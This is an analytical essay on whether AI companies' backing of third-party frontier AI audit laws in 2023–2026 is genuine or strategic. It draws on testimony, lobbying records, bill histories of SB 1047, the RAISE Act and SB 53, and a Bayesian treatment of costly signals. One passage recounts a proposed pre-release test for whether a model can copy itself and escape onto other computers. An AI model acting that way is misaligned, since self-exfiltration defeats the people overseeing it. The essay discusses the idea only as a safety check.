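# Whether AI developers' support for audit legislation reflects genuine commitment or strategic positioning

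## What audit laws require and how sincere support could be recognised

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation checks the company's safety practices. The audit laws of 2026 cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each law identifies these companies by some mix of computing power, revenue and spending. The laws deal with catastrophic risks. The state bills compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), set the threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

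In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed laws that would make such audits compulsory. Some developers, especially OpenAI, had earlier lobbied against similar rules. The change came amid public alarm, pressure from employees and a serious incident. Support given in those conditions could reflect a new belief about the risk, an accommodation to a law that looked likely anyway, or a commercial calculation. Because a company can easily support a weak requirement, judging between these explanations requires knowing what a given law would make the company do.

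### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

Most audit proposals start from a company's safety framework, the plan it writes and publishes for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). That paper is the most detailed guide to how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework.

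That check is a compliance audit. Suppose a framework commits a company to test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The compliance auditor looks for the test records, the dates and the name of whoever signed off. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough to control the risk. The assessor might find that the company ran every test it had promised but that the tests were too easy to reveal the danger. Illinois's SB 315 requires a compliance audit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is not yet law, would add an adequacy assessment of the biggest developers by an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private assessor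 that the government licenses to judge a developer's risk management.

The weakness of a compliance audit is that the audited company writes the standard. Homewood and colleagues point to a line in Anthropic's framework saying the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Because that wording is optional, no auditor could find a breach of it. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as speculative and subject to refinement. When commitments are this loose, the audit can turn into box-ticking. A company that expects an audit also has some reason to promise less. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with if-then commitments, in which a stated condition triggers a stated action.

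An adequacy assessment avoids this problem, but it needs an outside standard of what counts as good enough, and standards for the most advanced models are still new. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors both to verify a company's claims about its safety and security and to evaluate its practices against company policy, regulation and industry best practice. They concede that this works only if meaningful standards exist and companies have strong incentives to meet them.

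### The clauses that make an audit demanding

Two laws that both require an annual independent audit can impose very different obligations on a company. They differ mostly in their clauses on how the auditor is appointed and paid, what the auditor can access, what is published, and what happens after a bad finding.

Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. Financial audits ordinarily work this way too, with the familiar problem that auditors want to keep large clients. A small audit firm may feel this pressure more strongly, because one AI company could supply much of its revenue, and a firm that also sells the company consulting or model testing has another reason to be lenient. However, Homewood and colleagues note that auditors depend on their reputation. Brundage and colleagues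 would go further than banning result-dependent fees. They want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on clients. A law that lets a public body license or assign the auditor gives the company less control than one that lets the company choose.

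Access matters at least as much. Homewood and colleagues sort what an auditor might see into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | organisation charts, board minutes | how the company intends to govern itself |
| Procedural | internal reports, process documents | whether the promised processes exist |
| Operational | staff interviews, walkthroughs | whether people follow them in practice |
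| Technical | evaluation results, system logs, tests of the models | whether the safeguards work as described |

An auditor who sees only organisation charts and board minutes cannot tell whether daily practice has drifted from the plan. Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea in a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest matches the best current practice in the industry. The next, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. A statute can therefore promise "full access" and still produce audits that give only modest confidence.

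A company can have legitimate security reasons for objecting to an auditor's access. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach customer data of the bank Capital One. An AI company has to protect its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Safeguards include reading rooms on the company's premises, logs of every file the auditor opens, and limits on copying. A request for these is weaker evidence of evasion than a request to keep the auditor away from the records.

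Publication options range from complete secrecy, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Technology companies commonly advertise their security certificates but keep the underlying reports confidential. An AI company would probably like that arrangement too, because it would gain most of the reputational benefit with little risk of embarrassment. It also matters who writes the summary and who decides on redactions.

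Homewood and colleagues list three ways a company could respond to a bad audit finding: carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. Their own proposals are less strict than the third option. A legislature can add fines, compulsory corrective action or a government power to halt a model. For a company racing to release its next product, a two-month delay could easily cost more than the fine, so its position on the clause about bad findings may reveal the most about how much regulation it will accept.

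### How a company takes a position on a bill

Lobbyists can take more positions on a bill than "for" and "against". *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010), a guide from the Association of California School Administrators (ACSA), separates bills that the association's staff actively lobby for from bills it approves of but does not want to spend time and energy on. It also lists a "watch" position, meaning no position at present, and two conditional ones, "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". Conditional positions are hard for outsiders to interpret, because a company that will support a bill only if it is amended may want to fix a drafting error or to remove the one clause that would bind it.

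Official records often omit conditional support. Under the rules in the California State Senate's *Position Letters*, the committee's analysis lists only letters that plainly support or oppose the current version of the bill, so it leaves out "support if amended" letters. If the bill is substantially amended, an organisation must write again. A company could therefore spend a whole session negotiating amendments without being listed as a supporter or an opponent.

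A company can also choose to stay silent, which is easy when someone else is opposing the bill, as trade associations frequently do. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned an Illinois committee in May 2026 that the proposed audits would require private parties to make "highly subjective determinations". An association's stance is imperfect evidence of any one member's views. The historian Chapin (2019), reviewing work by the political scientist Peter Swenson on American health care, reports that associations that took positions against reform often did so without strong support from their members. But a member that disagrees can say so publicly, and one that keeps paying its dues without objecting has at least tolerated the association's opposition.

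Federal bills add a complication because they can preempt state laws, meaning that they displace state laws on the same subject. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), distinguishes express preemption, where the federal text itself displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer Congress's intention from the statute's structure and purpose. According to CSIS, the White House asked in March 2026 for a light national AI law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. A single federal bill may therefore impose an audit and remove state requirements. A company's letter of support for such a bill will look the same whether the company wants the audit or accepts it to get the state requirements removed.

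### Competing explanations for an endorsement

Genuine commitment means a company would keep supporting a rule even if pressure fell and the rule burdened it. Strategic accommodation means a company would prefer no rule but supports a tolerable one because it expects a worse one otherwise. Raising rivals' costs means a company supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than the company itself.

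Political scientists faced the difficulty of telling sincere support from strategic support long before AI companies began lobbying. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) call it the problem of preferences. What an organisation says it wants may be only its estimate of the best it can get. Suppose a company would most like no law, then a compliance audit, and last an adequacy assessment with a government power to halt models. It opposes both kinds of audit as long as "no law" remains possible. Once some law is certain, it supports the compliance audit, and its stated preference is true, because it does prefer that audit to the remaining alternative. Its letter to the legislature would be identical to one from a company that had preferred the compliance audit to "no law" from the start.

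Many drug companies supported the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the US health insurance reform, in exchange for concessions, though many of them seem to have preferred no act at all to one with those concessions (Broockman 2012, *The "Problem of Preferences"*). Broockman mainly studies Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans that became law in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support one major provision. Broockman concludes that business groups did not want the programme, and that they praised narrower alternatives as passage grew likely, in the hope of limiting what Congress would enact. His evidence comes from archives, including the groups' papers and recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls.

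This literature also offers reasons not to be cynical about business support. Swenson replied to Hacker and Pierson that businesses had also expressed clear support for welfare programmes in private communications and meetings, where there is less pressure to please the public. Other scholars add that a business may have reasons to understate its support. The dispute over the welfare state was still unsettled when Broockman wrote, so the same question about AI companies may be hard to settle within months of the event.

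The commercial explanation comes from the same debate. Swenson argued that large American firms, which already paid for pensions and other benefits, wanted the state to take over the burden so that they could compete better with smaller firms that paid for none. Audits would favour large developers through fixed costs. Some of the spending on lawyers' and managers' time is the same however small the review, and Homewood and colleagues caution that it may be too much for smaller AI companies. Laws that exempt small developers weaken this motive considerably, but large developers would still have an advantage over rivals of similar size that have done less to prepare.

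A company that chooses to pay for outside audits bears a cost that its careless competitors avoid, which Brundage and colleagues name as a risk of leaving participation voluntary. Such a company gains commercially if audits become mandatory for everyone. It may also believe in the requirement, and that belief may be why it paid for audits in the first place. Commercial advantage by itself is therefore not very strong evidence against sincerity. It would be stronger evidence if the company favoured only the clauses that burden others.

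Companies can also change their minds. Anthropic's Mythos model, released only on a restricted basis in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this led a White House committed to deregulation to consider government review of models before release. Executives could also revise their views on such evidence. Past opposition shows what a company wanted at the time, but the company may have learned something since.

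Different groups within a company can want different things from audit legislation. Executives answer to investors, lobbyists try to keep options open, and safety staff may welcome an auditor as an ally. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early to meet a deadline, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not taken to senior management. One group can therefore sincerely push for an endorsement that another accepts as a tactical concession. What the company does later depends partly on which group controls the lobbying budget.

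### Six tests

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, but genuine commitment and strategic positioning should lead to different conduct. Six questions apply to each case from 2023 to the end of 2026.

1. When did the company speak? Support while a bill's fate is open says more than support after passage looks likely. The test has a blind spot, because a frightening incident changes the politics and gives honest people a reason to change their view in the same week.

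2. What would the rule cost this company? CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Endorsing a requirement to do what one already does is nearly free. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed themselves to compliance reviews by May 2025, so a compliance mandate asks less of them than of a company with no such commitment. They had made the commitment with no law requiring it, though, and that deserves some credit too.

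3. Which clauses did the company back, and which did it resist? Public enthusiasm for audits sits badly with a private request to delete publication, or to let the company pick a friendly auditor. Where a company resists access on security grounds, one can look at whether it offers a workable substitute.

4. Do its private lobbying and its money agree with its public position? This is close to Broockman's own method, which is to compare what an actor says at different times and to different audiences. For AI companies the relevant record includes letters to legislators, the trade associations they fund, and payments to super PACs, the US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

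5. Does the support persist once the pressure falls? This comes nearest to the definition of genuine commitment, and it is the test with the least evidence so far. The audits in Illinois begin only in 2028. Until then one can watch whether a company defends the requirement when regulators write the detailed rules or when a later bill would weaken it.

6. What did other companies do under the same pressure? If every large developer endorses a bill within a few weeks, pressure is a sufficient explanation for any one of them. If some hold out at no visible cost, those that signed probably had a further reason. Hacker and Pierson's reminder that a single policy threatens some firms more than others applies here, because the further reason may be a difference in business model.

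The tests can give conflicting results, and some deserve more weight than others. Money spent against a bill's supporters is better evidence than an executive's interview in favour of the bill, as a small calculation shows.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. A press release in favour of audits comes close to this. A costly signal is an act that would harm an insincere company too much to be worth imitating. A company could send one by giving an auditor the right, before any law requires it, to publish critical findings, or by lobbying against an amendment that would spare the company a real expense.

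Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much each should move an observer. All the numbers in what follows are invented for illustration. Say that an observer begins with a probability of 0.3 that a company is genuinely committed, and 0.7 that its support is strategic, a category that here takes in both accommodation and the wish to burden rivals. A committed company would endorse the bill with probability 0.9. A strategic one would do so with probability 0.6, since endorsing is cheap and popular. After the endorsement, the probability of genuine commitment is

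(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The endorsement has moved the observer by nine percentage points. Now the company does something costly, which a committed company would do with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.1. Starting from 0.39, the new figure is

(0.39 × 0.6) / (0.39 × 0.6 + 0.61 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 (0.9 to 0.6) for the endorsement and 6 for the costly act.

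Using the same numbers, if the company endorses the bill and then never does anything costly, the probability that it is committed falls from 0.39 to about 0.22, below the original 0.3. A refusal to endorse is stronger evidence than an endorsement. It would lower the probability from 0.3 to about 0.10, because a committed company would seldom refuse.

As public alarm grows, a strategic company becomes more likely to endorse audit legislation. If its probability of endorsing also reaches 0.9, the same as a sincere company's, the ratio is 1 and the endorsement provides no information about sincerity. The same statement from an executive could therefore be weak evidence in a quiet year and no evidence in the month after an incident.

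The second step treats the costly act as separate evidence, which would be wrong if the company had merely promised the act in the same press release. The cost must also be a net cost, because a strategic company would willingly spend heavily to comply with a rule if it expected its competitors to suffer more.

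## Calls for regulation in 2023 and the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024

OpenAI asked for independent audits three years before it backed a law that would require them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The first was a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The second was a set of safety tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. The third was audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who would check whether a model met the safety thresholds.

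This would have been more demanding than a compliance audit, because the company would not have written the standard. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency, so he was not repeating an industry position. But Congress was not considering such a bill, so the proposal placed no obligations on OpenAI. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), not for the models that existed then.

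### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

Meanwhile, the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on systems it classes as "high risk". A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) disclosed documents that TIME magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. The most important was a seven-page white paper from September 2022, in which OpenAI asked European officials for four changes.

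OpenAI's biggest objection concerned general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT. Under the draft, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to think that people would misuse the system anyway. OpenAI argued that this would discourage providers from looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The point about incentives is a good one, but under OpenAI's proposal the provider would have assessed itself.

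OpenAI also wanted officials to:

- drop a clause that would have made a system high risk if people could mistake its text for human writing;
- let developers make safety updates without repeating the Act's conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the legal requirements), provided they rolled back any update that later looked harmful;
- narrow the high-risk uses in hiring and education, so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count.

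Perrigo matched three of the four requests to the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That text dropped the suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, and instead gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. It also dropped the clause on human-like text. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo found no match for the request about safety updates.

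However, Parliament's text was a negotiating position, and the EU adopted the final law only in 2024. Google, Microsoft and the US government had also lobbied in the same direction as OpenAI. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) describes a paper in which the US government warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible.

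The white paper is not strictly inconsistent with the testimony. It dealt with GPT-3 and ordinary uses in offices and schools, while Altman was talking about future systems that might be catastrophically dangerous. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two could also have changed minds at the company. A person could sincerely want licences for dangerous future models and light rules for software that drafts job advertisements. That position is also very convenient for the company, since it places nearly all of the company's obligations in the future.

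Other evidence is less favourable to OpenAI. A European Commission source with direct knowledge of the company's June 2022 meeting with officials told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Later in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. Leufer complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but resisted legislators' proposals to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

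The white paper contains no request for independent audits of developers, and CSIS notes that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations. By January 2026, OpenAI (2026) was describing itself as the first US-based developer to sign the code of practice accompanying the Act, while urging the EU to keep simplifying its rules.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California state senator Scott Wiener gave the companies a specific bill to respond to when he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed the final version at the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models.

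Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed it, which would have ruled out much of the optional wording that weakens compliance audits. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state's Attorney General sue.

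The audit clause changed a good deal between versions of the bill. The March version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, required developers to send annual certifications to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed a much stronger rule, under which a developer would, from 2028, need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before using a covered model commercially or releasing it. The final bill required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and allowed the Attorney General to demand the unredacted report.

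Legislators had therefore brought the audit forward by two years but no longer made it a condition of release. The clause was still fairly strong because the auditor had to check compliance with the bill's own requirements as well as with the company's protocol. The bill required "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, which an auditor could hardly judge without forming a view on whether the safeguards were good enough. The clause thus combined a compliance audit with part of an adequacy assessment.

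### Anthropic's conditional support

In a "support if amended" letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill in its current form. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions. It said its leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch.

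Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols, and that the state punish them for failing to implement the protocols or for lying about them. If a defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. This would give companies a financial reason to take precautions without officials having to specify them. However, damages can't undo deaths, and a company can pay only up to what it is worth, which the harms in question could easily exceed.

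In its letter, Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which was supposed to accredit the auditors, but did not ask them to delete the audit clause. Without the division, the certificate proposed in June could not have worked as written. An audit limited to what Anthropic wanted the state to enforce would also have been only a compliance audit.

In mid-August the Appropriations Committee adopted some of these requests. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between its own version and the original.

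| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to the state's Government Operations Agency |
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in liability | Included |
| Drop customer checks by cloud computing providers | Kept |
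| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Still too broad, in Anthropic's view |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Still too short, in Anthropic's view |

Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still had concerns, including about the audits. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would assess whether developers had taken reasonable care, so Anthropic feared that the audits might bring back enforcement before harm had occurred. It also noted that developers would have to undergo the audit but not adopt the auditor's recommendations. Yet it accepted that a good implementation could produce clear standards and a working audit profession, and it named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

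Anthropic told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, while the outcome was still undecided and much of the industry was attacking it. This is decent evidence of some commitment, because Anthropic had grounds to withhold its support. In July it had promised support only if legislators made all of its changes, and had left its position open if they made some. A company that had proposed amendments only to help kill the bill could have cited the unmet demands and declined to support it.

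The commercial explanation also has some merit. Anthropic already had a safety framework and called the cost of complying manageable, and it pointed out that some competitors had no such policy. Complying would have been a heavier burden for them. But Anthropic also accepted liability for catastrophes, which it would have faced like any other large developer. Its support was real but hedged, and it came after the company had helped to weaken the bill considerably.

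### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, 21 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists an amended version dated 19 August, so it was opposing a bill that legislators had already softened. In a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security. Federal agencies have the experts on biological and nuclear weapons, and states would compete for the same few people. Kwon also warned of a patchwork of state laws and of engineers and companies leaving California.

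The letter does not mention audits. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to having the Attorney General and a new state board enforce the rules. But he did not identify a precaution that OpenAI would be unable or unwilling to take.

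Google and Meta objected to the bill's substance. Google told Wiener that some provisions were not technically feasible and that the bill could punish developers who had acted responsibly. Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, was mainly concerned about liability for these open models. It argued that the bill would expose it to untenable legal risk for what other people did with them. This objection was serious because the final bill required reasonable care over derivatives of a model as well as the original, and a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The shutdown duty was less of a problem for Meta because it covered only models under the developer's control.

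Meta also complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist. Of the two companies' objections, this one is the most relevant to audits, because an auditor without a standard has little to measure against. Anthropic had made a similar point about how immature the field was, but concluded that the bill was probably still worth passing.

xAI published no comparable letter. Its founder, Elon Musk, posted on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, on the general ground that governments regulate products that may endanger the public. The post did not discuss audits. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so rivalry is an obvious possible motive. On the other hand, xAI was training very large models and had not yet published a safety framework, so compliance would have required more new work from xAI than from Anthropic or OpenAI.

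Trade associations fought the bill throughout. The Assembly committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

### Pressure from employees

In early June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Assembly committee quoted it at the top of its analysis of SB 1047. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that special corporate governance structures would not change this. They asked for protections for employees who raise concerns, including an end to agreements that forbid criticizing a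 former employer.

They did not ask for third-party audits, but the two ideas complement each other. An auditor who relies on documents chosen by the company will miss problems that an employee could point out. This makes Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower clause more significant. It wanted the clause to cover only false statements about the protocol and failures to follow it, because it feared leaks and spurious complaints. That change would have given less protection to an employee who believed the company was following an inadequate protocol.

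Two of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered OpenAI's letter in August. Both had resigned from the company because they had lost trust in its handling of safety. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill, and they did not expect Congress to act in time. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position. Kokotajlo's criticism carries some extra weight because he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

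On 9 September, after the bill had passed, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. They argued that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Current staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly contradicted their employers at some risk to their careers, so their support is stronger evidence of genuine commitment than a corporate press release. However, the signatories were a small, self-selected fraction of the people at these companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta still did not support the bill before Newsom made his decision.

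### Was a state law the wrong instrument?

The case for federal regulation is strong in principle. The harms from biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure can cross state borders, and the federal government holds the relevant classified information. Some members of Congress with no AI company to protect also had doubts about the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

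Anthropic accepted that national security might be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would have partly addressed OpenAI's concern about expertise. Anthropic's doubt about Congress proved justified for at least the next two years, as CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, describes states legislating without a federal AI framework.

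OpenAI's letter was weakest on what should replace SB 1047. Kwon named three federal bills that the company supported, describing one as backing the AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research resources, and the third as strengthening AI education. He also cited voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI. The letter did not mention the licensing agency or independent audits that Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. If OpenAI had objected only to regulation at the state rather than federal level, the letter was an obvious place to repeat that request.

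Kwon was also willing to let states legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, where different state rules could create a patchwork too. This fits his distinction between national security and other matters, but it means the burden of inconsistent state laws cannot have been the decisive objection. The warning that companies would leave the state was even weaker. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. It would have to keep its models out of one of the world's largest economies.

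OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules. Uniform rules are easier to follow, and a company may reasonably fear that the first state law will be a bad one. But a company that wanted no binding rules could have sent the same letter, because opposing the state bill in favour of unspecified federal action created no new obligations for it. The Assembly committee pointed out that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

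Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner highlights his concern about which models the bill covered. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and would impose strict rules on large ones even when people used them for harmless tasks. He did not single out the audits. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but Newsom dismissed its main argument. He then commissioned the expert report on frontier AI that preceded Wiener's successor bill, SB 53.

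## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: two laws without an audit requirement

After Newsom's veto, legislators in California and New York tried to require audits through less ambitious bills. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began in March 2025 with a demanding audit clause, and California's SB 53 gained a milder one in July. Legislators removed both clauses before the final votes, and several developers then praised what remained.

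### How the RAISE Act lost its audits

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting when the act took effect. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, reported any breaches, and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The company would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the state's Attorney General could have demanded the full one.

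The auditor had to check compliance with the act's own safety rules, one of which banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The requirement therefore combined a compliance audit with part of an adequacy assessment, as the clause in SB 1047 did.

Published accounts disagree about when the RAISE Act lost its audit clause. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act with an audit requirement in December 2025, and amendments removed it in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual audit among the act's requirements. Both are mistaken, because the clause was gone before either chamber voted on the bill. New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time legislators amend it, and the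 New York State Senate's print B has no audit clause. Open States, which tracks state legislation, dates print A to 3 June 2025, print B to 9 June and the votes in both chambers to 12 June. The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment shows that Hochul signed print B's text, since it repeals the text "as proposed in" print B and its Assembly companion bill.

The mistaken accounts probably all come from print A. A California Assembly committee that made the same error in July 2025 linked to that print and described fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, along with a $10,000 penalty for retaliating against an employee. The March text has the employee penalty but sets the other fines as a percentage of computing costs, while print B has the $10 million and $30 million fines but no employee penalty, so only print A can have had both. Davis Wright Tremaine also says the audit report would go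 to the state's homeland security division, which the March text never mentions. The audit clause was therefore very probably still in the bill until 9 June, three days before the vote.

It is less clear who wanted the audit clause removed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written in the week the bill passed, mentions concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits but does not say who raised them. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, criticized the bill's pre-release rules and liability standard. Developers had an obvious interest in removing the clause, but that does not prove that any of them asked for its removal.

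In a less visible change, Print B also dropped the March text's requirement that each safety protocol be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The replacement was a vague duty to enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act. Even an auditor hired voluntarily would therefore have had less to check the company's conduct against.

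Hochul weakened the act in other ways. A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes the following year. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the whole text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reports that the talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won a somewhat stronger version. The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, no longer bans the release of unreasonably risky models. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier figures. It goes beyond SB 53 by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and by setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting most serious incidents.

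### A clause that lasted 47 days in California

In its final report in June 2025, the working group that Newsom set up after his veto recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders check those practices. By early July, Wiener's SB 53 required large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it did not require audits.

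The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and treated the RAISE Act's passage as a sign that audits mattered, although New York had dropped its audits five weeks earlier. Wiener agreed to add an audit clause, and the committee approved the bill 9–0 on 16 July despite renewed industry objections (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

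According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the clause would have required each large developer, from 1 January 2030, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. The auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days, and could itself have been fined up to $10,000 per violation.

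This was much weaker than New York's original clause. It required a compliance audit that would have begun more than four years later. The public would have learned little from it, since the summaries were exempt from California's public records law and would have appeared only in an anonymised annual report. But the auditor would also have had to say whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions, which would have put some pressure on companies that write their commitments in optional language.

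The privacy committee chose 2030 because few firms could carry out the audits. Commenters on the working group's draft had pointed to the shortage of qualified evaluators, the lack of standards and the difficulty of getting access to models. The committee replied that governments can help create useful markets, and that a four-year delay would give auditors time to prepare. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that supporting the clause in 2025 would have placed little burden on a developer in the short run.

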